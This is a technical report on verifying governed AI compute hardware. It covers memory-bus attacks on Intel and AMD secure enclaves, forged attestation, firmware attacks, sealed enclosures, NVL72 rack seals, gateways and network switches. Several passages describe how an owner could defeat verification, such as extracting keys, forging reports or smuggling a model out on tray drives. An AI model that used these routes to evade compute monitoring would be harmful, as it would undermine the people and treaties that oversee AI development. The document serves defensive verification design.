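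Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach data the processor should keep separate. Members of the same team did this in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. That attack made a memory module report more capacity than it had, as a security notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing explains. Manufacturers responded by adding a check at start-up. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the newer interposer evades this check.

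TEE.fail and Battering RAM both require physical access, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. The owner of governed compute has that access and control. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard, and KU Leuven, where some of its developers work, warns that maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. Inspecting the memory slots afterwards may therefore reveal nothing, so any evidence of tampering has to come from a seal around them.

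Recording a server's memory traffic cost much less than experts had assumed. Earlier work put the price at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at $1,000, including the instrument that records the signals.

The low cost weakens Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 argument that software backed by confidential computing might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack it. TEE.fail did not need a major effort, and a company could easily hide a $1,000 purchase and a few minutes' work by one technician. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which these attacks contradict.

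### What the attacks mean for accelerators

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. The key let them sign a statement that any software they chose was running under full protection. On a system that also requires proof of a protected Nvidia GPU, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed every check while running GPU workloads with no protection.

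The attacker forged the host's statement, which the verifier relied on to show that the GPU was part of the same protected machine. The attack did not require the GPU's private key. A seal around the accelerator package would not have helped, because the package was working as designed.

By extracting the key from one opened server, an owner could also hide what many other servers are running, since a stolen key can sign false statements about software on any processor. As with a forged location check, random inspections would probably miss the one opened enclosure.

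Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting statements only from listed processors known to be in secure places. For governed compute, the verifier could list every processor it had sealed inside a server. Someone with a stolen key could then impersonate only one listed processor, and the verifier could investigate if the same identity appeared to be in use on several machines. The owner could still lie about the server whose key was stolen.

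### How the makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD had responded similarly to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

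These replies are consistent with what the makers had promised. The makers designed the features for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the machines, but customers used the features to avoid having to trust the operator. A maker may still fix a flaw that is out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD released updates for it in December 2025, although the flaw was outside the threat model.

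An update is unlikely to stop the memory attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for new hardware is not realistic and notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better.

Several projects have responded by trying to prove that a machine is in such a data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), for example, proposes tying protected virtual machines to a known site. This can reassure a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than an anonymous operator, but it gives little assurance to a verifier who suspects the cloud company, unless the verifier also controls access to the building.

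### Attacks through server firmware in 2026

Two results from 2026 show that an owner may not need to open the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers used only software to run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan server chips and read out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The secret is stored in one-time fuses, so a firmware update can close the flaw but cannot replace a secret that someone has already copied. If a verifier seals a used server, the owner may already have its processor's keys.

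The other attack, called Fabricked, starts from the server's ordinary start-up firmware. According to Tom's Hardware, this firmware is supposed to lock the settings that control how data moves around an AMD processor. A malicious version can skip that step, which lets the attacker read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD already treats this firmware as untrusted in its threat model because the cloud provider controls it, so the protection should have held even against a malicious version.

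A strong enclosure would stop the memory-bus attacks, but an owner could still send altered firmware through the management port. A server boundary therefore needs an internal component that checks the host's firmware before the host starts.

### Enclose the host's memory or stop trusting the host

The memory attacks leave a designer with two sound options. One is to put the host's memory inside the tamper boundary. The other is to assume that the owner controls the host completely and rely on it only to pass data along.

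Sealing the whole server is a practical way to enclose the memory. At eight accelerators per server, 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 servers, which would have 300,000 memory slots if all were like the Supermicro machine. A verifier could not check that many slots regularly, but it could monitor 12,500 enclosures. A combined board such as the GB200's can put the host's memory inside a smaller seal. Its memory is soldered in place, so it has no slots for an interposer, although an attacker could still try to probe the wiring.

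Treating the host as untrusted works well for functions that run entirely on the accelerator, such as checking its own licence. This approach suits export controls, because a smuggler who takes an accelerator will control whatever host it ends up in.

Verifying a workload is harder if the tamper boundary leaves out the host, because the host loads the model, sends the accelerator its instructions and, in Nvidia's current design, manages the protected environment. To avoid having to trust the host, the accelerator or a Guarantee Processor beside it would have to check the model, code and data itself, and encrypt everything it sent to the host. Until such hardware exists, a verifier who wants evidence of what a machine is computing should insist on sealing the host and its memory.

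### A certified enclosure around a small computer

Private Machines, a company in New York, has built a sealed enclosure that can hold a complete computer. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers its ENFORCER R1, which has a Level 4 enclosure under FIPS 140-2, like IBM's card. The certification site sec-certs listed a successor, the R2, as awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025.

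The company's *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* describes a metal box inside another metal box, with a tamper-sensitive membrane wrapped completely around the inner one. A security microcontroller constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks what comes back. If the signal is wrong, or if sensors detect an attack through temperature or voltage, the microcontroller erases its keys. The manufacturer will not restore a unit after tampering. Like IBM's card, the unit has no maintenance role.

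The certificate does not cover the computer inside. Turning the computer on even once permanently invalidates the certificate and turns a status light blue. The certified product is therefore a device for storing and using keys, with its computer switched off. The company's marketing, as it appears on HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page, calls a related model a "Level 4 certified cloud-ready server", which gives the impression that the certification covers a running server.

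The enclosure is still relevant to the memory attacks because its membrane surrounds both the processor and the memory slots. An attacker would have to get through it to insert an interposer. The security microcontroller also keeps working after the computer starts. But the certificate is not evidence that the sensors remain reliable amid the heat, vibration and electrical noise of a running computer.

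The inner box holds one small motherboard with up to four memory modules and five drives, and the parts list includes no GPU. Processors on boards of this kind typically use about 10 to 100 watts, and a metal case can release that much heat to the air. Supermicro's eight-accelerator server, by comparison, can draw 13,200 watts.

Even so, the membrane might not be the main obstacle to cooling a sealed server. A designer could put liquid-cooled plates on both sides of the membrane at the lid and base, so that heat crossed it without any pipes going through. The lid and base have a combined area of 0.8 square metres. By the formula used for the package, 13,200 watts crossing a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick would cause a temperature difference of about 8 °C, compared with 375 °C for a single accelerator package. The plates and the joints between layers would increase that difference, and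 each server would need pumps inside the seal and more height in the rack. Replacing a failed pump would mean breaking the seal.

Connections would need more new engineering. Everything that enters or leaves the ENFORCER passes through two ribbon cables, and users reach it over an encrypted session on a serial port. An accelerator server also needs thick power cables and fast network links. Each opening for them would interrupt the membrane, and the designer would have to show that an attacker could not insert a probe beside the cable. Radio sensing, which has already detected needles inside a running server, could help monitor the space behind those openings.

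The ENFORCER filters its incoming power so that an attacker who measures the supply learns almost nothing about the computer's activity. A server that draws thousands of watts would need a much bulkier filter. The filter would also make an external power meter less useful to a verifier, so the meter would have to be inside the filter and sign its readings.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an attempt to install several of these components in working servers and pay experts to break them. The company is modifying two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that will keep running real workloads on them. It aims to verify where the accelerators are, how the owner is using them and which model is loaded.

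A removable control module is central to the design. It contains a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The system produces its evidence in five steps:

1. The control module starts before the host and checks the firmware of the server's components.
2. It provides the server's identity, which auditors can compare with the machine's physical location, and signs measurements of power use.
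3. The host processors and GPUs use confidential computing to attest to the software and the model.
4. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic record how much data enters and leaves, but not its contents.
5. A separate computer in the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt linked to earlier ones.

Because the control module starts before the host, altered host firmware cannot interfere with its check, as it could with a check that runs on the host. But an attacker with access to the circuit board might let the module check an approved firmware chip and then switch the host to a different one. The tamper boundary therefore has to enclose the firmware chips and their wiring as well as the module. Lucid's description of the first version does not mention a sealed enclosure.

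The institute's attackers will set their own test plan, which Lucid will not see in advance. Their tests will cover debug connections, substituted firmware chips, forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. The two sides will agree on publication rules before testing begins, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Lucid has allowed 18 months and had published no results by early December 2026.

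The project has four measures of success:

- Estimates of computation from power readings should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system should detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs.
- It should detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid should fix every vulnerability that the testers rate as high or critical.

An error of 10% would be small for two servers but serious for a large fleet. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each sustain 10^15 operations a second. An owner who knew the estimates were consistently 10% too low could hide 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 12 days. Random errors would matter much less because they would largely cancel out across thousands of servers. The tests would be more informative if they reported bias separately from random error.

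The claim about which model is loaded looks the most vulnerable, because it depends on confidential computing in the host, which TEE.fail broke. Lucid's comparison of several kinds of evidence should make some lies harder, since an owner who forged the host's statement would also need power and network readings that matched the declared job. But two models of the same size and design would use about the same power and produce similar amounts of traffic, so those readings would not reveal a swap between them.

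Lucid acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty and cannot detect work on undeclared hardware. It also describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators as unsolved, mainly because many devices sit on the data path and it is hard to prove that each was installed correctly. With one control module per eight-accelerator server, a fleet of that size would need 12,500 correctly installed modules.

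## The rack as the boundary

Sealing whole racks would leave a verifier with far fewer enclosures to watch than sealing servers. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, a rack seal would also enclose the NVLink switches and cables that let 72 accelerators work as one machine. Harack and colleagues think a pod like this is probably a useful unit to enclose, because its makers designed it for the training and inference jobs that states might most want to check. (Inference means running a finished model.)

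### Inside a GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's *Hardware* guide describes the DGX GB200, the company's own version of the GB200 NVL72. The rack has 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays, two ordinary switches for management traffic, and eight power shelves. The back of the rack holds the coolant pipes, a metal bar that distributes power, and cartridges of copper cable that connect the trays.

Each switch tray contains two switch chips, each with 72 ports, enough to link it to every GPU. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through one switch, and losing a switch tray removes a ninth of the NVLink capacity without cutting off any GPU. The cables are passive, so they contain no electronics that could detect a probe.

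The switch trays also run the software that controls NVLink, and each has a management controller and a root of trust. If a connection limit relied on that software, these parts would belong to its bypass sets. The rack is the smallest single enclosure whose seal would cover both these parts and all 72 accelerators.

| What crosses the rack's surface | In the DGX GB200 |
|---|---|
| Power | Mains supplies to eight shelves, about 120 kilowatts in total |
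| Liquid | Coolant for the GPUs and host processors, in and out |
| Air | Cooling for network cards, drives and power supplies |
| Fast network links | Up to 144 ports, eight on each compute tray |
| Management | Links from the two management switches; serial ports on the NVLink switches |

This version has 144 network ports, twice the number with the four-cable trays assumed earlier. Supermicro lists its GB200 rack as 2.24 metres high, 0.6 wide and 1.07 deep, which gives a surface area of 8.7 square metres, or 0.12 per accelerator. That is well above the estimate for 18 stacked chassis, but only about half the figure for separately sealed four-accelerator servers.

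### Vera Rubin and later racks

The current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The Decoder reports that its four cable cartridges hold 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles. The main changes are inside the compute trays, which no longer have cables, hoses or fans. A circuit board called a midplane connects the parts instead, and Nvidia says this cuts tray assembly from nearly two hours to five minutes. According to Fast Company Middle East, removing the fans made the midplane possible, because the board would have blocked the airflow in an air-cooled tray.

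A tray without fans would also suit radio sensing, because a single fan caused most of the false alarms in the desktop experiment. But the rack probably uses more power. Nvidia doesn't publish a figure, and Spheron, which rents out GPUs, traces the common estimate of 190 to 230 kilowatts to one analyst. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, including their share of the power for the site's other equipment.

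Later designs will change the rack again. Kyber puts 144 accelerators in one rack and replaces the cable cartridges with a rigid board. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in July, however, that Kyber had been delayed to 2028. Nvidia has also announced the NVL576 and NVL1152, which join several racks into one pod. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip research firm, describes these as the first Nvidia systems to use optics built into the chip package for scale-up links.

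### Encryption across the whole rack

Vera Rubin extends confidential computing from the server to the rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus inside. A customer could then check the whole rack as one protected system. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises near-native performance. That would improve on Blackwell, where confidential computing noticeably slowed NVLink transfers.

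One reason for sealing racks is weaker if the data on the copper cables is already unreadable, because a designer could then seal each server and leave the cables outside. However, the owner's software may still control both ends of each cable.

The encryption also depends on every processor in the group keeping its keys secret. A rack has 36 hosts, and an owner who extracted a key from any of them, as in the TEE.fail attack, might be able to add an impostor to the group.

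*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for AI developers who want to protect their models from the most capable states. These include shielded rack enclosures to contain radio emissions from the systems that process the most sensitive models. The owner wants the shielding to work. A verifier could use the same metal enclosures for radio sensing, but would have to add sensors and seals that the owner could not defeat.

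### The argument for the rack

The case for the rack as a natural boundary has four premises:

1. The fastest links stay inside.
2. One rack matches a unit of work.
3. Racks have a standard form.
4. Existing chips can go inside without redesign.

No NVLink traffic leaves an NVL72 rack, so a designer has to protect only the slower network, which has about an eighth of the bandwidth that leaves a sealed server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps on the links between individual chips very difficult to introduce, and suggests tapping traffic between servers, racks or pods instead. Taps between NVL72 racks can avoid the NVLink connections only because Nvidia put the switches in the same cabinet as the accelerators.

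Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every step sends a burst of traffic between GPUs. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* explains that in an NVL72 rack this traffic stays on NVLink. A Rubin rack's 20.7 terabytes of HBM can also hold many copies of a one-terabyte model. Harack and colleagues would license pods instead of single chips because the models that most need governing run on more than one chip.

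One rack can now do a significant amount of training too. Nvidia lists 1.26 × 10^18 eight-bit operations a second for training on a Rubin rack. At 40% of that rate, the rack would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about seven and a half months. In the earlier example of a fixed set, which assumed slower accelerators, this took 4.4 years. So sealing a rack and cutting its outside links would not be enough to keep its owner below the threshold.

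Larger jobs still need many racks. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard installation of eight NVL72 racks, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack system with five types of rack. In the larger system, one type of rack stores working data from users' conversations and another speeds up answer generation. An NVL72 in this system exchanges intermediate data with neighbouring racks as well as sending answers to users, so a verifier could not judge its work from the answers alone. Nvidia's account of the Rubin platform, republished by WWT, treats the data centre as the unit of compute.

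The NVL72 follows MGX, a set of rack and tray designs that more than 80 companies support. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* reports that Nvidia has published the drawings and 3D models through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that matches these dimensions would be easier to deploy, but an attacker can use the same drawings to build a practice rack. The rack's contents also vary. Lenovo fits six or eight power shelves, and Supermicro offers a choice of cooling units, so a verifier would have to approve a separate list of openings for each version.

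**Existing chips.** A rack enclosure needs little cooperation from the chip's designer, so Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to develop. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. For a $3.1 million rack, that would be under $31,000, excluding inspectors' pay.

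Existing chips have no built-in way to destroy themselves when the rack's enclosure detects a break-in. The enclosure could erase keys and cut the power, but an intruder would still leave with 72 working accelerators. Without redesigned chips or a destructive device on every board, a rack seal is much better at exposing a treaty violation than at stopping a smuggler.

### Openings for heat

The coolant pipes are a smaller problem than the air because they need much smaller openings. Suppose liquid removes 100 of a GB200 rack's 120 kilowatts and warms by 10 °C. That takes about 2.4 litres of water a second, which can flow through a pipe 4 centimetres wide. Air would have to remove the other 20 kilowatts. If it warms by 15 °C and moves at 2 metres a second, it needs an opening of about 0.55 square metres, or 40% of the rack's front, and another of the same size for the exhaust.

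A verifier could cover openings that large with the metal foam that Petrie and Aarne suggest, but the foam would restrict airflow and make the fans work harder. Vera Rubin's fanless trays should remove most of the need for air. For liquid cooling, Supermicro sells a unit that fits inside the GB200 rack and has two pumps that technicians can replace while it runs. The unit could keep the chips' coolant in a closed loop behind the seal. Technicians would then have to open the seal to replace a pump, but the second pump could keep the rack running until the next scheduled visit.

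### Repairs and intruders

The trays are made to come out easily. Lenovo says technicians can service the trays in its GB300 version without draining the coolant, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports Nvidia's claim that assembly and servicing are now 18 times faster. This also helps thieves, because although a full Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, someone who got through the seal could remove the accelerators four at a time.

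Fast removal also makes supervised repair more practical. An inspector could watch a technician swap the whole tray, and the technician could then diagnose the fault elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips. Those cameras could record every swap.

Someone also has to check the replacement trays, because an owner could hide a device in one. Harack and colleagues propose a facility that the prover and verifier control together, since each might suspect the other of altering hardware it had tested alone. Such a facility could keep a stock of approved trays.

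Removing a broken tray from the rack is also a risk. Each DGX GB200 compute tray has four data drives with a total capacity of about 15 terabytes. An owner could copy a one-terabyte model onto them, report a fault and send the tray out, bypassing any network monitoring. The inspector should keep or destroy the drives, or the designer could leave them out of the rack.

Spare capacity can make these visits less frequent. The DGX GB200's power shelves can supply twice what the rack needs, so half of them could fail before the rack had to stop. StorageReview (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer switch trays allow maintenance without downtime, so a rack could probably keep working with one out of service. The accelerators are the limiting factor, since a rack would need about 19 spares to stay shut for four years at the 5% failure rate.

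Unlike a sealed package, which has no space for tools, a rack has gaps where an intruder could work, and spare connectors and power for any device left behind. An owner who opened the rack once could attach a recorder to the NVLink connectors or plug a small computer into an unused drive slot. The Decoder reports that a Vera Rubin rack has 1.3 million components, so an inspector would be unlikely to find one extra part by looking. Comparing a tray's weight, X-ray images or radio measurements with those of an approved tray might work better.

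Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between each pod and other hardware, so that nearby equipment cannot pick up its signals. The gap would also help cameras see anyone approaching. But it would take up a lot of floor space. Leaving a metre between racks 60 centimetres wide would make each row about 2.7 times as long.

### A gateway machine for the rack

Harack and colleagues propose a specialised gateway machine to record what enters and leaves a pod. They suggest it might commit to complete files or messages instead of every packet, which would reduce the number of records. If neither side trusted the other's gateway, two independently designed machines could compute the same commitments, with only the prover's machine keeping the readable data.

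Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway mainly for a building's outside connection, but they expect some of its functions to run on separate devices, perhaps one per pod. Besides hashing the contents, the gateway rewrites parts of each packet's header and changes its timing, because an owner could use either to send hidden messages. The new header values come from random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together, so neither can choose them.

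A gateway could easily handle the traffic of a rack that only serves users, but training across racks is much harder. Cankaya and colleagues use a single 100-gigabit link as their minimum, and a Rubin rack's network ports can carry up to about 1,300 times as much. The owner would have to buy many gateways for each rack or accept a much slower connection.

The gateway could also help check what a rack has in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending random data into a cluster and confirming that the data fills most of the memory, leaving little room for a hidden model. Nvidia lists 75 terabytes of fast memory in a Vera Rubin rack, including the hosts' memory. Filling it at one gigabyte a second would take almost 21 hours, during which the rack could do little else. Over a 100-gigabit link, it would take about 100 minutes. The verifier would also have to account for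 the drives, where an owner could store the model during the test.

### Pods that span several racks

The NVL72 fits a whole pod in one rack, but some other systems spread a pod over several. Nvidia's GB200 NVL36x2 spreads 72 GPUs over two racks, each with nine compute trays and nine switch trays, according to the company's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 accelerators in 12 racks and scale-up switches in four more. Google's TPU v4 pods connect 4,096 accelerators across 64 racks.

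The table shows how much of each pod a single rack leaves outside. The NVL576 row assumes 72 accelerators in a rack.

| System | Accelerators in the pod | Accelerators per rack | Share of an accelerator's partners in other racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | 72 | None |
| NVL36x2 | 72 | 36 | 51% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 32 | 92% |
| NVL576 | 576 | 72 | 88% |
| TPU v4 pod | 4,096 | 64 | 98% |

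The weakness of a rack seal varies across these systems because it depends on the wiring as well as the number of partners. A TPU v4 rack arranges its 64 accelerators in a cube, four along each side, and links each one to six neighbours. Of the resulting 384 link ends, only the 96 on the faces of the cube connect outside the rack. Sealing the rack would therefore reduce the number of link ends that need encryption by three-quarters, even though almost all of the pod is outside the rack.

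Sealing a CloudMatrix rack would help less, because scale-up traffic to any other rack travels over optical cables to separate switch racks. The verifier could require encryption on those cables or put one wall around all 16 racks. The wall would enclose the fast links, as an NVL72 seal does, but the enclosed space would be closer to a small hall, with room for people to walk inside.

This difference could complicate a treaty between the United States and China. If each side had to seal its racks, the seals would enclose complete pods at an American NVL72 site but only parts of pods at a Chinese CloudMatrix site. The Chinese site would need more encryption or larger enclosures to give the same assurance.

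The rack is a larger boundary than ordinary eight-GPU servers need, because a seal around each chassis already encloses the NVLink switches. Sealing a rack of eight such servers would put 64 accelerators, rather than eight, behind one seal. It would reduce the traffic crossing the seal per accelerator only if the servers communicated mainly with one another through a switch in the same rack.

### What makes a boundary natural

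A natural boundary for monitoring data follows the edge of the group of accelerators joined by scale-up links. That edge is the chassis in an eight-GPU server, the rack in an NVL72 and a block of 16 racks in CloudMatrix. The NVL72's group is confined to one rack largely because its links are copper, which works only over short distances at these speeds. ServeTheHome notes that copper uses less power than optics and is more reliable. The NVL576's optical links remove copper's distance limit, so a rule meant to last should specify the scale-up group rather than the rack.

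Technicians replace trays, so the tray is the natural unit for maintenance even when the rack is the natural unit for data. A rack seal makes sense when enclosing NVLink is worth the effort of supervising tray exchanges, as it could be for connection limits and traffic records. A rack seal is harder to justify for a location check, which a package seal can protect.

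## Network switches and optical links at the edge

A sealed DGX GB200 rack still has up to 144 network ports, and a designer has to decide which equipment beyond them needs protection. Encryption lets most of that equipment stay under the owner's control. The main exception is a switch that does arithmetic on the data passing through it.

### From the rack to the rest of the hall

Data bound for another rack first goes to a network card in the accelerator's server. The card divides it into packets and passes them to an optical module, a small plug that turns electrical signals into light. A glass fibre carries the light to a switch, where a second module turns it back into electrical signals. The switch chip reads each packet's address and forwards the packet. In a large cluster, a packet may pass through five switches. Some operators also use optical circuit switches, which steer light from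 one fibre to another without reading the data.

In *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, the cloud company Lambda counts about 655,000 optical modules in a data centre with 128,000 GPUs, and 1,440 large switches in a cluster of 41,472 GPUs. At those ratios, 100,000 accelerators would need about 510,000 modules or 3,500 large switches, compared with 1,390 racks.

The table assumes that the sender encrypts the data and only the receiver can decrypt it, except where a switch has to compute on the data.

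| Equipment | Inside or outside a boundary | Use as a checking point |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Inside if it does the encrypting; outside if the accelerator encrypts first | All scale-out traffic through that card |
| Optical module | Outside | Possible if the verifier supplies the module |
| Fibre | Outside | A splitter can copy the light |
| Ordinary switch | Outside | Addresses and amounts of traffic only |
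| Switch that computes | Inside | Contents too, because it decrypts them |
| Optical circuit switch | Outside for secrecy; inside if it enforces a connection limit | Which racks it connects |

Each optical module usually has its own signal processor, so an owner could swap one for a lookalike that records everything. Nobody could inspect half a million modules regularly, but a recording of encrypted data is useless without the key. An owner who controls an ordinary switch can copy or drop encrypted packets and read their addresses, which the switch needs, but can't read their contents.

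### The network card as a checking point

Petrie and Aarne model their retrofitted checking point on Nitro, Amazon's system for its cloud servers. Nitro moves security-sensitive work from the host processor to a separate card, which helps keep customers' virtual machines apart. A customer who takes over the host therefore doesn't automatically control the card.

A network card is replaceable and can encrypt what leaves the server. It is also usually simpler than a host processor, so attackers have less to exploit.

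Amazon's Nitro cards protect Amazon and its customers from other customers. Amazon can trust the cards because it controls them, but in governed compute Amazon would be the prover, so the verifier would need a card that Amazon could not reprogram. Petrie and Aarne expect this change to be possible but costly, because the largest cloud companies already have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters.

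NVLink traffic also bypasses the card. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) calculate in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that a Blackwell GPU has nine times as much bandwidth over NVLink as over its scale-out network.

According to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture*, a Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 BlueField-4 cards as well as its ConnectX-9 network cards. A verifier has to cover both kinds, because data can travel through either. An owner might also leave the approved cards in place and plug another into a spare slot, so the accelerator should refuse to exchange data with any card it cannot authenticate.

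Even complete coverage of one server would not reveal the size of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software can show the whole layout, but it runs on the owner's machines. Control over the decryption keys would still limit the cluster, and no card would need information about all of it.

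The scale-out network may also be the wrong place to learn what the hardware is doing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya prefers to tap the front-end network, which carries prompts and answers. The scale-out network mostly carries tensors, large arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of the text that produced them. It is also faster and more sensitive to delay than the front-end network.

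Cankaya would draw the perimeter for inference around a few hundred accelerators, so that the tensor traffic stays inside it. Training would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps that sample the fast links.

Those taps might use passive splitters, pieces of fused glass that send part of the light down a second fibre. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope. However, an even split halves the light that reaches the receiver. Cankaya says it is an open question whether splitters will work reliably at the speeds of modern links, which send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying this.

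### Switches that add up gradients

During training, accelerators often work on different data and then add together their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. In a common method where the network doesn't do any of the adding, the accelerators pass partial sums around a ring, and each sends almost twice as much data as its gradients contain. If a switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its gradients once and receives the total.

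Nvidia calls its version of in-network computing SHARP. *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports that the company's Quantum-X Photonics switch has 14.4 teraflops (trillion floating-point operations a second) of computing power for this work.

A switch cannot usefully add numbers encrypted in the ordinary way, because the sum of two encrypted values does not decrypt to the sum of the originals. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that these switches would have to become flexHEG devices too. Each would decrypt the incoming data, do the calculation and encrypt the result before sending it on.

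The switch then needs the same physical protection as the accelerators. With 144 ports, it may hold keys for 144 neighbours, so an attacker who breaks into one switch could read or forge data from all of them. If every switch held these keys, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 3,500 more sealed enclosures. Sealing an NVL72 rack already covers the NVLink switches inside it, but not the scale-out switches outside it.

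The simplest alternative is to turn the feature off and accept almost twice as much traffic from each accelerator during these sums. That would slow some training runs but let the switches stay outside the boundary.

The accelerators could also hide their numbers in a way that still lets the switch add them. Suppose one accelerator holds 3 and another holds 5. The first adds a secret 40 and sends 43, and the second adds a secret 17 and sends 22. The switch returns the sum, 65, and the receivers subtract the secret total of 57 to get 8. The inputs and the answer never appear in the switch.

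This method is exact for whole numbers, but large secret numbers would cause rounding errors in the floating-point formats that training often uses. It also does not stop a compromised switch from returning a false total. The accelerators could check a random sample of the sums, which would add some traffic.

### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch typically contains tiny movable mirrors that direct light from one fibre into another. Google uses 48 of these switches to connect the racks in a TPU v4 pod, and can change how the racks are connected by moving mirrors instead of cables.

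Optical switches that steer light with mirrors cannot add gradients or inspect packets, so they can stay outside a boundary that only has to keep data secret. An owner might turn a mirror to send light to a recorder, but would capture only encrypted data.

Optical switches that steer light with mirrors could enforce a connection limit. A verifier could lock the mirrors so that light passed only between approved racks, whatever the link speed or data format. The mirrors' controller would then have to be inside a tamper boundary, and so would the fibre connectors, because otherwise the owner could run a fibre around the switch.

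The switch's mirrors could also make sealed racks easier to maintain. If one rack fails, the switch can connect a spare in its place, and the failed rack can stay shut until the next supervised visit. The spare would need advance approval, because an owner could otherwise use a false fault report to bring in undeclared hardware.

### Moving the conversion to light inside the package

In most switches, signals cross 15 to 30 centimetres of circuitry between the switch chip and the optical modules at the front panel, according to Patel and colleagues. Co-packaged optics puts the conversion to light inside the switch chip's package, so the electrical path is a few millimetres at most. NVIDIA says the longer path can lose up to 22 decibels, leaving less than 1% of the signal's power, while the shorter path loses about 4 decibels, leaving about 40%.

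This removes places where an attacker could attach an electrical probe: the long traces on the circuit board, the module's connector and the module itself. The attacker now has to get into the package to reach the electrical signals.

A switch's laser modules can stay outside the seal because they do not need to handle data. They supply steady light, and the optical parts in the package write the data onto it. Lambda's Q3450-LD switch has 18 removable laser modules, each supplying eight ports. Broadcom also makes its light sources replaceable because, according to ServeTheHome, they usually fail more often than other parts.

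Lambda says the rest of the optical path is inside a sealed package, but that does not make it tamper-resistant. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* reports that each Quantum-X package has six detachable optical assemblies and 324 optical connections, 36 of which bring in laser light. A tamper boundary would have to cover the joints where those assemblies detach.

Fibre is easier to bring through a seal than copper. A single coated fibre is about 0.25 millimetres wide, slightly narrower than the smallest holes that Immler and colleagues drilled in their mesh covers. It carries no electric current, so it does not act as an aerial that leaks radio signals from a metal enclosure. The data still needs encryption, because an attacker outside the enclosure can tap the fibre by bending it until some light escapes.

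Co-packaged optics make inspection and repair harder. A technician can remove a suspicious plug-in module and send it to a laboratory, but has to take the switch out of service to inspect a co-packaged part. One detachable Quantum-X assembly carries as much data as six 800-gigabit ports, so replacing it interrupts several links. According to Patel and colleagues, buyers' concerns include difficult field repairs and the number of links one fault can affect.

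Repairs may at least be less frequent. NVIDIA claims a tenfold improvement in resilience, mainly because there are fewer optical parts to fail. Rojas (2026) reports in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* that the optics had a median temperature of 36 °C in tests, compared with 51 °C for plug-in modules.

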